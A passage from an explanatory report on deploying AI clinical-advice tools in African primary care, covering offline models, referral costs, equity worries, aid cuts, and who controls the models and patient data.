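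These percentages don't apply to a rural clinic, where nobody has scanned the patient or listed the possible diagnoses. The loss may be larger there. The small Llama 3.1 8B chose the right level of care far less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Nigerian fever cases.

Working offline also makes mistakes harder to find. Aletheia sends no information out of the clinic, which protects patients' privacy but prevents a health ministry from seeing when Aletheia gives the same bad advice in many places. It also has no built-in way to receive corrections. A clinic with an unreliable connection could use a large model when online and a small one when offline, then upload the small model's advice later for review.

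### When the clinic can't act on the advice

A woman who is bleeding heavily after giving birth may need a drug to make her womb contract, a blood transfusion and an operation. A model can recommend these, but the health worker may be unable to provide any of them. In Rwanda, drones deliver blood within minutes to places hours from a hospital by road. But Rinaldi (2026), in *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA*, reports that aid cuts are about to close some of the rural clinics where the drones land. Members of parliament had already counted 128 health posts (the country's lowest level of clinic) that were not operating, and others were far from the communities they were meant to serve, according to allAfrica's *Health Posts to Offer More Services, Officials Say* (2026).

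Staff may not use the supplies a clinic has. Penda's officers tested few of the patients at risk of diabetes, despite having laboratories in their clinics. Of the 65 patients with a diagnosis of diabetes in the trial, 49 started treatment. More patients therefore missed out on care because they weren't tested than because they weren't treated after a diagnosis. Agweyu and colleagues don't report whether the officers failed to order the test or the patients couldn't pay for it. A better model might help with the first problem but not the second, which only money would help.

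Referral has costs that don't appear in a clinic's budget. If a tool led a clinic with 15,000 visits a year to send one more patient in every 100 to hospital, and the journey cost each family $10, families would pay a total of $1,500 a year, two and a half times the fee for the model. If 20 such clinics sent patients to the same district hospital, it would get about eight more patients a day. These numbers are invented, but they show why a programme may need to pay for transport and hospital staff as well as software. Otherwise the poorest families will stay at home, and the hospital may turn others away.

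### Would poor patients get software while rich ones keep doctors?

Critics of Horizon 1000 have mostly written about electricity, upkeep and aid cuts. A more basic objection is that patients in rich countries would have doctors who use AI, while many patients in poor countries would have only the AI. Gates and OpenAI say the tools will support health workers, not replace them. But Jerving reports that Gates also speaks of "virtual doctors", and a government that can buy advice for $600 a year may feel less pressure to hire another clinician.

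Gates fears the opposite, that the profit motive would keep AI in rich countries. He calls this "a great injustice" in allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). Both fears could come true in different places. A town with a good internet connection might get AI instead of a doctor, while a village with no connection might get neither.

Sands describes how the Global Fund and the government of Chad sent mobile clinics to screen people for tuberculosis in camps that house more than a million Sudanese refugees. There were no radiologists to interpret the results, so the choice was between AI and nothing. However, this AI was not a language model, and it arrived with a mobile clinic. The example supports using AI as part of a working service, but it is weaker evidence for sending AI advice to a clinic that lacks everything else.

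Cullinan reports that Sands also expects less resistance to AI in poorer countries because it would make up for a shortage of health workers. But some African countries have unemployed health workers whom their governments can't afford to hire. There, the fair comparison is between AI and the health workers the same money could hire.

Rwanda seems to be expanding its health workforce and its use of AI together. Two years before the launch of Horizon 1000, it set out to quadruple that workforce in four years, and Cullinan reports that it had almost done so. This is hard to reconcile with Gates's estimate that a fourfold increase would take Rwanda 180 years. The two claims may refer to different kinds of staff, or one may be wrong. Either way, a government shouldn't give up on hiring because of Gates's estimate.

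### Does AI make aid cuts easier to defend?

iAfrica reports that development assistance for health fell by nearly 27% in 2025, after the United States and then other large donors cut their funding. Gates told Reuters that AI could help the world "get back on track". Donors who want to spend less may find that idea attractive. Adegoke writes that nobody has tested whether AI can make up for lost aid, and Rinaldi asks whether a new digital layer can strengthen a health system while the clinics and supply lines around it collapse.

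Suzman told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that AI's efficiencies can't make up for the billions that governments have cut. He also told Rinaldi that the foundation sees traditional health funding as the base that AI should add to. Sands is more hopeful about efficiency, and thinks AI could help donors and governments get much more from each dollar.

The Kenyan results support Suzman's caution, because any benefit from the tool was modest. Advice for clinical officers also doesn't help patients whose clinic has closed. The critics' fear can also be checked. If a ministry's spending on staff and medicines falls in the districts that get AI tools but not in similar districts without them, the software is replacing care, even if its funders did not intend it to.

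*Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* also raises the question of fairness to health workers, who may be blamed for the tool's errors if a clinic introduces AI without training, supervision and clear rules on responsibility. The comment recommends spending on all three, and on people who monitor errors. It also calls for safety results to be reported separately by region, language and gender, because a good average can hide poor advice for a minority.

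### Who controls the models and the data?

Most of the strongest models come from a few American companies. Suzman acknowledges in the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026) that a few wealthy countries hold most of the data, infrastructure and markets behind AI. A clinic that depends on a foreign supplier can lose its tool if the price rises, the company withdraws the model or their governments fall out. The sudden cuts in American aid show that this risk is real.

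African officials want more control. Jean-Philbert Nsengimana, chair of the Africa HealthTech Summit, says Africa must build AI, according to allAfrica's *Nsengimana* (2026). Ingabire told the launch event that models should learn from Rwanda's own data and address its problems. But Rwanda is also working with OpenAI and talking to Anthropic about a national health data system, so its government seems to want influence over foreign technology more than independence from it.

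Building a leading model would cost far more than most African governments could spend, but they can control much of the rest of the system. A tool like AI Consult sends text to a model and gets text back, so the model is fairly easy to replace. The valuable local parts are the patients' records, the instructions based on national guidelines, and a private set of test cases with doctors' ratings. If the health ministry owns these, rather than the first supplier, it can test a rival's model and switch to it without starting again.

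Patient data need protection too. Munim and colleagues point out that sending patients' information to outside servers conflicts with the rules of many health institutions. Penda removes patients' names before sending the data, but a detailed medical history can still sometimes identify a person in a small community. A contract could forbid the supplier to keep the text or use it for training, although a poor country may find this hard to enforce.

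Open models, which anyone can download, reduce the dependence further. Aletheia still relies on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but Alibaba can't switch off the copy on a laptop in Soroti. A ministry could keep a downloaded model ready in case its main supplier fails, though the advice would be somewhat worse until it found a new supplier.
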